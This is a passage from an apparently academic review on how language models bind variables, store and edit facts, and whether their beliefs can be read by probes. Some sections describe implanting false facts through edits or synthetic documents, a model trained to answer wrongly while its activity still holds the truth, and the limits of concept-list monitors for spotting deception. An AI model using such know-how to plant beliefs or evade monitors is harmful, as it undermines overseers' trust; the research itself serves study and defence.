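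In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms point to the same group, so the two precise ones can correct the vague one. This correction became harder when the researchers put a lot of irrelevant text between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and positional information had almost disappeared for every group in the first half of the list except the first. The researchers suggest this may be why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts. The models they tested date from 2024, so newer ones may not have the same weakness.

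### From words to roles and back

In these tasks the model looks up a fact stated in the prompt. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the model also has to work out a rule. The task uses the ABA and ABB patterns that Li and Webb later used to train small networks. For example, the model might be given "cup, sky, cup; pen, dog, pen; hat, sea, …" and have to answer "hat". Llama3-70B solved 95% of these problems, and Yang and colleagues traced its method to three groups of attention heads.

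1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words within each complete pattern. At the second "cup", they look back to the first "cup" and copy its place in the pattern instead of the word. This marks the third word as having role A.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* look back from the end of the prompt to the third word of each complete pattern. They find role A both times and predict that A comes next.
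3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word with role A in the unfinished pattern and copy it, giving "hat".

The researchers separated roles from words by comparing patterns such as "cup, sky, cup" and "sky, cup, cup". Both end in "cup", but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying the relevant heads' activity from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer that the other rule would give. Switching off the most important heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers switched off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of them to do as much damage.

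Each of these tests used only 20 prompts. The roles were also not completely abstract, since the output of the first two groups of heads still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues think this might help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

### Following a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied variables in the programmer's sense. They trained a small transformer on 17-line programs that gave letters values and then asked for the value of one letter. A shorter program might be:

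- b = 8
- q = b
- k = 3
- z = q
- What is z?

The answer is 8, because z is q, q is b and b is 8. The line about k is a distraction. The longest chains had four steps.

At first the network learned only that the answer was a digit, and got about 12% right. It then jumped to 56% by choosing the number on the first or second line, which was often correct because long chains tended to start there. It learned to follow the chains only much later, and then got more than 99.9% of new programs right.

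Wu and colleagues traced the method by changing the number at the start of a chain and copying the network's activity on the changed program into its run on the original, one place at a time. In the example, the value would move from "8" to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and then to the question. One attention head helped with both the second and the third step, which suggests that the network had learned a reusable operation. The network also kept values and variable names in separate parts of its state space. Swapping only the value part had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time.

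They describe the result as an addressable memory. This is close to the memory Gallistel and King said a brain must have, except that it lasts only while the network is processing the program.

The account is incomplete for four-step chains, where the researchers could trace the value only partway. The network also kept its old shortcut of taking the number directly from the first line. It usually still did this when the answer was there, and followed the chain only when the shortcut would fail.

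### Order in a picture

A vision-language model has to match words with things in an image. Its vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, which a language model then processes together with the question. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (2026), Cui, Prakash and colleagues studied five such models using images of three objects, such as coloured squares in a row. One task was to name the colour of the square to the left of another square.

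The researchers copied activity at the last word of the question from one image's run to another's. In layers 20 to 22 of Qwen2-VL-7B, this made the model name the colour of whichever square was in the copied position. From layer 23 on, it made the model name the copied colour. So the model first identifies the position and then retrieves its colour, much as the text models do.

Most of the information about place comes from the vision encoder. A probe trained on the parts of the image containing objects distinguished the three positions almost perfectly. It also divided the empty background into strips that lined up with the objects, so the encoder had spread information about the layout over the whole image. The language model adds its own order tags, but they matter mainly when the encoder's information is poor or missing. Strengthening the encoder's signal across whole photographs corrected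 up to 55% of the models' earlier mistakes about where things were.

This is more like a map than a sentence, because a square's place on the left is part of what the image shows, whereas the order of boxes in a list gives no information about the boxes.

### Whether the tags are variables

Fodor's rules of inference apply to any sentences of the right form, so a mechanism that follows them needs something like variables. It has to keep track of what each one stands for and treat all its possible values alike.

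The experiments found much of this. Feng and Steinhardt's tags worked with different names and countries and carried over to other tasks. The experiment with cod found a pointer that could exist without its target. Llama3-70B applied its rules to arbitrary words. The results also show that later layers use roles and addresses to select what to do next. This bears on Chalmers's computational thesis, which McCoy and colleagues' study had left mostly untested.

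In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably move from one idea to another only by association. They point out that on one leading theory, a system with structured representations makes inferences only if the structure itself causes the step from one thought to the next. Yang's and Wu's interventions are evidence that this happens in their two narrow tasks, since changing a role or a value changed the answer as the rule predicts.

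Gottlieb and colleagues also cite two arguments that transformers lack the necessary mechanisms. Tommi Gröndahl has argued that they don't use variable binding. In an early version of this work, *Do Transformers use variable binding?* (2022), Gröndahl and Asokan trained the transformers BERT and RoBERTa on rules with one vocabulary and tested them with another. The models could copy or reverse strings of new words but completely failed to classify them. Gröndahl and Asokan concluded that transformers use the input as an external memory instead of binding variables internally. They withdrew this version because of an error in their code and posted a new one in 2023.

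Even if the result holds, it shows only what two networks learned from particular training, and Li and Webb found that more varied training can change the result. Using the input as a memory is also compatible with variable binding. In Wu's network, the vector for "b" in the line "q = b" comes to hold the value 8, which doesn't appear on that line, so the network has stored something there that it can use later.

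The other argument is Colin Klein's, as reported by Gottlieb and colleagues. It holds that language models represent structure but probably don't have structured representations, because of permutation invariance, which means that attention by itself treats words as an unordered collection. A model therefore has to get word order from information about position, so one could say that being second is just another fact about the banana and not part of any arrangement.

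But computers often store a list as scattered records, each containing the address of the next. The records can be in any physical order, and the list is still structured because the program follows the addresses. If a language model uses its tags in the same way, permutation invariance doesn't prevent its representations from being structured.

Interference is a better reason for doubt, because these models confuse neighbouring tags, while an ordinary program doesn't mistake the ninth item in a list for the tenth. Limitivists expect graded errors of this kind, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted their bell curve after seeing the errors, so the fit doesn't confirm a limitivist prediction about the size of the errors.

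The mixture of strategies is less damaging, because a program can use variables and also have a shortcut for easy cases.

The largest open question is whether models track the role each thing plays in a relation. Most of the binding experiments paired different kinds of thing, such as people with countries or boxes with objects. A tag that links the two is enough for such pairs, just as linking Ann with pie is enough to record that Ann loves pie, since pie can't love anyone. If John loves Mary, the model also has to record who loves whom. Feng and Steinhardt's separate tags for people and countries might do this, but only if the model assigns them by role and not by type of word. Dai and colleagues say they did not study cases where something changes role during a text.

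Wu's programs come closer, because any letter can appear on either side of the equals sign and "q = b" is a different instruction from "b = q". But the programs use a single relation in a fixed word order, and the network learned nothing else. McCoy and colleagues' edits suggest that GPT-OSS distinguishes subjects from objects in ordinary sentences, but do not show whether it uses the same kind of tag.

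## Whether single facts can be found in a network's weights

The tags and pointers that a language model uses for binding last only while it processes a prompt. But a model can say which city the Eiffel Tower is in without being told in the prompt, so its weights must hold that information in some form. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that a network like theirs has no discrete state for any single fact. Their network had only 73 adjustable numbers, though, and models with billions may be different.

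A model might store a fact in one of three ways. The record might be local, held in a few weights that store little else. It might be spread over weights that also serve other facts, but in a way that still lets an editor change one fact alone, as with the two weights that gave the number of legs for both dogs and birds. Or there might be no separable record, so that nobody could change one fact without changing others.

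### Keys and values

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which processes each word's vector separately. The feed-forward parts contain about two-thirds of the model's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a memory. One set of weights consists of keys (k₁, k₂, …) and the other of values (v₁, v₂, …). For an input vector x, the output is

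f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + …

where f sets negative numbers to zero. Each key measures how well the input matches some pattern. The better the match, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to the word's vector.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and found the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each one. Graduate students recognised at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. These patterns are phrases and topics rather than facts. A typical input also activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual value. The output is therefore usually a blend of values, which is evidence against the idea that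 the memory has one entry per fact. The account remains in use, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), whose title states its main finding.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with a method called causal tracing.

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its internal activity.
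2. Run the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" a less likely answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one piece of the original activity. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that piece carried information about the answer.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the model's representation of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity of one middle layer at the end of the name recovered 8.7 points, and the feed-forward parts contributed more than attention did. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject as soon as the subject's name is complete.

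To test this, they tried to write new facts into one of these layers. Their editing method, ROME, treats the layer's second set of weights as a grid W, in which the key k retrieves the value Wk. The simplest way to make k retrieve a new value v is to add

(v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

to W. ROME adjusts this formula to disturb other keys less.

Suppose the layer's output is a single number, 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. The Eiffel Tower has the key (1,0), the Colosseum has (0,1), and the weights are (1,−1). To move the tower to Rome, the formula adds (−2,0), which makes the weights (−1,−1). The tower now gives −1, and the Colosseum still gives −1. But the edit also changes the output for keys similar to the tower's, even when it shouldn't. If the Louvre has the key (0.8,−0.6), its output falls from 1.4 to −0.2, which is slightly closer to Rome than to Paris.

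In practice this spreading was limited. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, each replacing a true answer with a false one.

| | New answer more likely than old | Same, with the prompt reworded | True answer still more likely for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| After training one layer on the new fact | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
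| After a ROME edit | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

In their best-known example, Meng and colleagues edited a larger model, GPT-J, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then treated the tower as being in Rome when a prompt asked about travelling there from Berlin, and it suggested places in Rome as nearby sights.

### Editing a layer that tracing passes over

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layer where tracing locates a fact is also the best one to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, and many appeared to lie outside the layers that researchers usually edit. The editing method ROME still achieved, on average, more than 96% of the greatest possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing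 results raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason is that the edits succeeded almost everywhere, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, where success varied more. Tracing still never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

This matters because the success of ROME had seemed to confirm that the middle layers store facts. Each layer adds its output to a running total for the word, so edits to many different layers can change the total. If 7 + 5 + 2 ought to come to 20, adding 6 to any of the three numbers will fix the sum, but this doesn't show which number was wrong. Similarly, a successful edit shows that a layer can override a fact, but the fact may have come from somewhere else. Tracing still shows where the model's activity carries the answer, but not which weights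 put it there.

### Consequences that edits miss

In a language of thought, a belief can serve as a premise in any inference that needs it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call this inferential promiscuity. If a model stored facts this way, changing a fact should also change whatever the model infers from it.

*But is it really in Rome?*, an essay based on informal tests, mostly of GPT-2, shows that ROME edits often fail when the prompt doesn't name the subject. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model still put the tower in Paris when the prompt started from Paris. Another edit made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, but the model still answered "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films. An edit about where cheese comes from had no effect when the prompt used the word "fromage".

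A larger test, RippleEdits, covered 5,000 edits and six kinds of consequence. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that changed the weights scored below 50%, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

Some of these failures result from a flaw in the test. A person who hears that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome doesn't know what now stands in its place in Paris, so there is no right answer for the edited model to give. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by writing, for each false fact, a detailed description of a world in which it was true. They implanted 24 such facts, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. AlphaEdit, a newer method for editing weights, often implanted one part of the description but not a coherent whole.

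Training the model on 40,000 invented documents for each fact worked much better. The researchers tested one false fact, that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, by asking for smart-oven code and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. On tasks like these, the trained models mostly answered as if the false facts were true, and they usually kept to them when another model argued against them. Variety in the documents was a major reason, so a fact seems to become available for many inferences when training presents it in many settings. These results don't show whether the model ends up with one well-connected record of the fact or many narrow ones.

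### Changes nobody asked for

Edits also change answers that should stay the same. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) reports such changes far outside the edited fact's subject area. It predicts them from how much the model's representations of two facts overlap, as in the Louvre example. Averaged over several models and editing methods, its predictions correlated with the observed changes 62.2% better than those of an earlier measure.

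Overlap also explains why damage accumulates. Random keys in a space with 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, like features in superposition, so one edit barely affects an unrelated fact. But the combined effect of n edits on that fact is about √n/64 times the effect of an edit on its own target, which is 0.05 times after ten edits and 1 times after 4,096. Real keys evidently overlap more than random ones, because *But is it really in Rome?* reports that ROME could make only about ten edits before the model's performance declined. Its successor MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, and *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes it as effective for up to 10,000 facts, so the earlier limit came at least partly from the method.

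Training on documents can also do harm. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that a model trained to accept one false fact became worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River". Its scores on three general ability tests didn't fall, so those tests didn't detect the damage.

### Facts that run one way

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, and when the name came first, it supplied the description from the name 50% of the time. When a question reversed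 the training order, accuracy was at most 0.1%. After name-first training, a model given the description assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

They also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It could name the parent 79% of the time, for example that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked it to name these parents' children, it was right only 33% of the time.

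A key-value memory would behave like this. Training on "A is B" teaches the model to produce B after A by giving A's key a new value, but it doesn't give B's key a value that leads to A. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simple model, in which forward facts fill one block of the weights and leave the block for reverse facts at zero. ROME edits also work in only one direction, as Meng and colleagues acknowledged.

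The reversal failure depends on how the model was trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversed task for GLM, which learned by filling in missing text, and 0% for Llama, which learned by predicting the next word. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders nearly removed the gap, and concluded that the models did understand inverse relations and that the problem was word order. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) gives a deeper explanation, that transformers fail to connect what they learn about a concept when it appears under different names.

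Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign that models trained to fill in missing words learn one fact that works in both directions. Such models answered at least 99.5% of reversed questions about 1,000 made-up entities correctly, but the score fell to 0% if training never hid the first name, so that the model never had to predict it. The internal activity for a fact was also far from the activity for its reverse, and a probe could not find a consistent shift from one to the other. The researchers conclude that the model learns two entries, one for each direction. The evidence from distances is weaker than the evidence from training, because they measured the activity just as the model was about to produce two different words, which could itself explain some of the distance.

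Models trained on ordinary text do much better, probably because many facts appear there in both orders. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in its original context, and the strongest models, from late 2025, had encoded 95–98% of them. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed that order. The gap shrank from 9 points to 2 when the model could reason before answering. Reversed questions were no harder when they were multiple-choice.

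Calderon and colleagues take the multiple-choice result to mean that models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a model could also pick the right option by recalling the fact only in the forward direction. One of their questions asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from Oasis and recall where it first played. A model that reasons before answering can do the same by suggesting several bands and checking each one.

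### The same fact in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt. So the model can make the inference but doesn't apply it to facts stored in its weights.

Attention explains the difference. If the prompt says that Daphne Barrington directed a film and then asks who directed it, her name and the film's title both already have vectors. Attention heads can match the title in the question to the title in the statement and find the name from there. Either the name or the title can serve as the cue. A fact stored in the weights, however, can be retrieved only with a cue that appeared in the right place during training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that written reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model can retrieve a fact from its weights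 in reverse. Reasoning can still help by turning what the model does retrieve into text that attention can search in any direction.

Facts in the prompt are therefore more like sentences than facts in the weights are. But a sentence can be available for inference without being a belief. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt could make Llama use a false claim in its work, though the model often abandoned it in a debate.

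Sutradhar and Roger tried to close this gap in a small model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it on documents about as many as 10,000 false facts, and before each document they placed a prompt that stated its fact in a marked place. They then put new false facts in that place. On simple questions, the model acted on the new fact without mentioning the prompt in 86% of cases, compared with 9% before training. The marked place works somewhat like Fodor's belief box, since the model uses whatever sentence is put there as a premise. When challenged, the model still gave up these facts more easily than models gave up facts trained into their weights.

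### How separate the records are

The clearest local records of facts are the ones ROME creates. Each is the product of two vectors, added to the weights of one layer, and subtracting it would restore the original model exactly. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this form to work out which layer was edited. But ROME is designed to put each record in one layer, so these records don't show how ordinary training stores facts.

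The evidence suggests that a simple fact about a named subject, such as where a landmark is, is stored across shared weights, but that an editing method can change it almost without affecting other facts. ROME's edits carried over to reworded prompts and left facts about most similar subjects unchanged. But the edited record is more limited than a belief, because someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can use that belief to answer questions about both the tower and Rome, while the edited model needs a separate edit for each. People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure as complete as GPT-3's.

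General knowledge is probably the least likely to have a separate record in a network's weights. After training on documents about a false law of gravity, Slocum's model used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The true law is connected to much else the model had learned, which may be why the false one didn't fully replace it. But the true law could still have a record of its own, because a person with a discrete belief about gravity would also be hard to persuade of a false law.

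Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too strong for simple facts, at least if it means that nobody can change one fact without widely disturbing the rest. Their question about which of two beliefs Inspector Clouseau used is harder to answer. Editing can't answer it for a model, because overriding one fact would leave the other to support the same conclusion. Causal tracing might answer it by showing which fact the model retrieved before reaching its conclusion, but Meng's and Hase's teams traced only prompts that required a single fact.

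## What it takes to read a belief from a network

A researcher who wants to know what a network believes has to decide what to look for, and that depends on the format of the network's representations. If the network has a language of thought, the researcher can look for its sentences and for whatever works like Fodor's belief box. If its beliefs are positions in a state space, the researcher needs a way to translate a position into a statement. If believing is only a tendency to behave in certain ways, the researcher may not need to look inside the network.

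### A running record of thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls for research that explains AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes. His long-term goal is thought logging. A thought logger would use the computational facts about a system and any relevant facts about its surroundings to produce a running list of what the system judges, wants and supposes. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

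No log could list every tacit belief, so Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments or the most important attitudes, or letting users search for what they need. He would also like logs to show which attitudes led to which others. Such a log would show which belief Inspector Clouseau used.

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined a similar task, in which he knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from them. Nobody has that much information about a brain, but researchers have nearly all of it for an artificial network. They still lack an agreed theory of what gives an internal state its meaning. Chalmers finds two main principles in the existing theories. On the information principle, a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when there are cats. On the use principle, a state represents cats if it leads to behaviour directed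 at cats. Probes test for information, and causal interventions test for use.

Chalmers says his programme doesn't require a language of thought. He would count a thermostat's setting as a goal in a broad sense, and a mouse's mental map as something like a belief. The states described by the log's sentences would not have to be sentences themselves.

### Why a list of concepts is not enough

None of the existing methods comes close to producing a thought log. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to locate facts, handles one fact at a time and doesn't obviously extend to goals. An ordinary probe needs separate training for each proposition, and the researcher must already know when the proposition is true, which is easy for a board game but much harder for ordinary life. Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to read the positions of pieces from a network trained on the game Othello,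 and when they edited the activity to change a piece's colour, the network's moves fit the edited board.

The text a model writes while it reasons already consists of propositions, and sometimes includes goals and probabilities. But this text can be wrong about why the model gave its answer, and it probably leaves out a lot.

Chalmers also suggests running a sparse autoencoder continuously to produce a log of active features. The largest one that Templeton and colleagues built for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. But some of these features may not be concepts. One was active when the model flattered people, and a system can flatter people without having a concept of flattery.

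A list of concepts also doesn't show how the concepts are combined (the binding problem) or what attitude the system takes toward the result. If the list contains "Ann", "Ben" and "trust", the system could believe, want or merely suppose either that Ann trusts Ben or that Ben trusts Ann, so the list is compatible with at least six log entries.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem arises in practice. It tests a method from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the method finds the direction in the model's activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that word. The words with the strongest directions at any moment form a list that a monitor could read before the model writes anything. But "the model plans to deceive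 the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" would give much the same list.

Dawlah and colleagues gave three models sentences about pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse. They varied the word order and grammar so that the two sets of sentences differed only in who acted on whom. They then trained probes to tell whether a given person was acting or acted upon. Guessing would score 50%.

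| Activity the probe received | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| A random part, matched in size to the word list | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| The part behind the word list | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The models' activity therefore distinguished the roles, but the word list lost almost all of this information. More flexible probes did no better.

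The scores of nearly 99% in the top row are not evidence of role-filler independence, because those probes were tested on the same pairs of people they had been trained on. When Dawlah and colleagues left one pair out of the training, even the probe with all the activity scored only 28.3% on that pair, which they attribute to the way they set up the test. The part behind the word list is also sometimes relevant to roles. Removing its ten strongest directions at the person's name cut Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on questions about who did what from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions had little effect.

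### Probes that output statements

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to read whole statements from a language model's activity. They gave Tulu-2-13b short texts about two people, each with a name, a country, a job and a favourite food. Their probes had to output all six facts, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos), from the activity alone. The method has three steps.

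1. Four concept probes check the activity at each word for names, countries, jobs and foods. Each probe has one direction per item, such as "Laos", and reports the item whose direction matches best, or nothing if no match is good enough.
2. A binding test measures how similar two words' activities are within 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions, where words that belong together have similar activity.
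3. The program pairs each country, job and food with the name that scores highest on the binding test.

The researchers found the 50 dimensions using the binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt had discovered. They moved two people's tags to the midpoint between them, so that the model's answers about who lived where were no better than chance. Then they calculated which small changes to the model's representations of a name and a country would together restore the right answer.

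They trained the concept probes only on simple template sentences, then tested the whole method on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. They counted an exact match when all six facts were right and nothing else appeared. They also computed an overlap score, the number of correct facts divided by the number of different facts in the two lists combined, so five right and one wrong gives 5/7, or 0.71.

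| Text | Exact match, asking the model | Exact match, probes | Overlap, asking the model | Overlap, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

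In the last two rows, the model's answers were wrong but its activity still contained most of the facts in the text, which is why such probes are useful. The binding test was essential, because replacing it with 50 random dimensions cut the exact-match score on templates from 97% to zero.

The probes can decode only a very small language, though, and they never detect the relation itself. The program outputs LivesIn because Laos is a country, so it would fail on a text that also said where Alice was born. The binding test is also symmetric, so Alice matches Laos exactly as well as Laos matches Alice. In "John loves Mary" it could show that the two names belong together, but not who loves whom. Feng and colleagues leave roles to future work, and found the test too noisy to distinguish the second person from the third in a text about three people.

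They describe the probes' output as the model's beliefs about the text, but it is closer to a record of what the text says. A model could represent the same six facts whether it treated the text as true or as fiction, and the probes would not show which.

### Probes for truth

Researchers use truth probes to read the attitude too, by detecting whether a model treats a statement as true. In the simplest version, they record the model's activity for many true and false statements, average it for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Moving the activity along the resulting direction can make the model treat false statements as true, so the direction has some effect on its behavior.

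*How well do truth probes generalise?* tested whether such probes work beyond their training data. Each of its probes for Llama-2-13b-chat was trained on 400 questions, and the best recovered 92% accuracy. This is good evidence that truth, or something closely related to it, has a fairly general direction in that model.

A probe trained to distinguish true statements from false ones may detect some other property instead. People choose the training statements, so they can include only those they already know to be true or false. The true statements in such a set may also be the ones that are widely believed or that an encyclopedia would contain, and a probe could learn any of these properties. Language models also have to predict text by writers with many different opinions, so a probe may detect what the writer of a text would accept.

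Collin Burns and colleagues tried in 2022 to avoid using labels. Their probe gives a probability p to a statement and q to its negation, and training minimises

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But neither term depends on which statement is true, so a probe for what Alice thinks would do just as well, provided that Alice always accepts exactly one of the two statements. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023 by adding the word "banana" or "shed" to film reviews at random. The probe often learned to detect which word had been added.

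Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann report another failure in *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*. Probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones did badly when the researchers inserted "not". A probe that gives similar scores to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" is evidently not measuring belief. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system trained only to predict words could still have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true is often useful for other goals, including prediction. In their view, whether language models keep track of truth is mostly a question for experiment.

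### Translating activity into sentences

Some newer methods produce ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns a pattern of activity into a description, and the other rebuilds the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards the pair only for rebuilding the pattern accurately, but the descriptions also became more informative as training went on. This method comes nearer to thought logging than a set of probes does, because nobody has to choose the possible statements in advance.

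Rebuilding is a useful check because a description that fits any activity equally well wouldn't help the second model. But it doesn't guarantee that every claim in the description is true. The two models could come to use certain wordings as a private code, or the description could mix helpful details with invented ones.

A fluent translator can also infer much from the text the target model was reading. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, earlier methods of this kind reported nothing the translator couldn't have learned from that text. A better test would use information the text doesn't contain, such as a false fact trained into the target model but not the translator.

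Even an accurate translation of a network's activity into English is little evidence about the format of its representations. Suppose one network represents "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" as tensor products, and another gives each sentence an unrelated pattern. With enough examples, a translator could learn to output the right sentence for every pattern in both networks. The subject, verb and object in its output would come from the translator's own command of English. An earlier probe also supplied the sentences itself. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) looked for facts about beakers of coloured liquid in a network's activity by writing each candidate fact in English, encoding it with a language model and comparing the result with that activity.

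Translators could still provide evidence about format if researchers trained them without some combinations and then tested them on those combinations. McCoy and colleagues did something similar when they fitted their formula with some filler-role pairs missing.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists think that format is irrelevant to belief. Eric Schwitzgebel, who has defended the view since the early 2000s, holds that to believe something is to have, closely enough, the dispositions that go with believing it. Someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge will tend to look there when they want some, feel surprised if it is gone, and conclude that they needn't buy more. No single disposition is essential, just as someone can be sociable and still dislike some parties.

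This view deals well with cases in which someone neither clearly has nor clearly lacks a belief. Schwitzgebel discusses gradually forgetting the surname of someone he knew at college. At some stage he can pick the name out from a list but can't recall it unaided. If beliefs are sentences in a box, the sentence must be either in the box or not. A dispositionalist can say exactly what he can and can't do, without also having to decide whether he "really" believes that this was the person's name.

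Language models produce many such cases. The edited model, for example, places the Eiffel Tower in Rome for some questions and in Paris for others. Chalmers suggests that Schwitzgebel's idea of "in-between believing" may fit models whose answers depend on how they are asked. Feelings are a difficulty because nobody knows whether a language model can feel surprise. Schwitzgebel has proposed a substitute, "belief*", which leaves questions about consciousness aside.

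The view also explains why format seems irrelevant in other cases. If aliens traded with us, kept promises and argued about history, we would say they had beliefs before anyone examined their heads. We wouldn't take this back if we found that they had no inner sentences.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that attempts to match a model's internal features with beliefs and desires are too fragile unless grounded in behaviour. Feng's work partly supports them, because it measured the probes' success against facts that the model could normally report. But the model's behaviour after the instruction "Always answer the opposite." was misleading. A dispositionalist can rightly reply that the model was still disposed to answer correctly without that instruction. However, a system has far more dispositions than anyone can test, and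 internal evidence can help predict the untested ones, so a dispositionalist about belief can still want probes.

Behaviour may also be inconclusive. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein asked whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. They found the model's behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. That 2024 evidence is a poor guide to current models.

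### The reply from experiments

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum replied to Schwitzgebel in 2018. They hold that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, and that psychologists find out what the relation is by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs. On their view, these findings explain dispositions, among other things.

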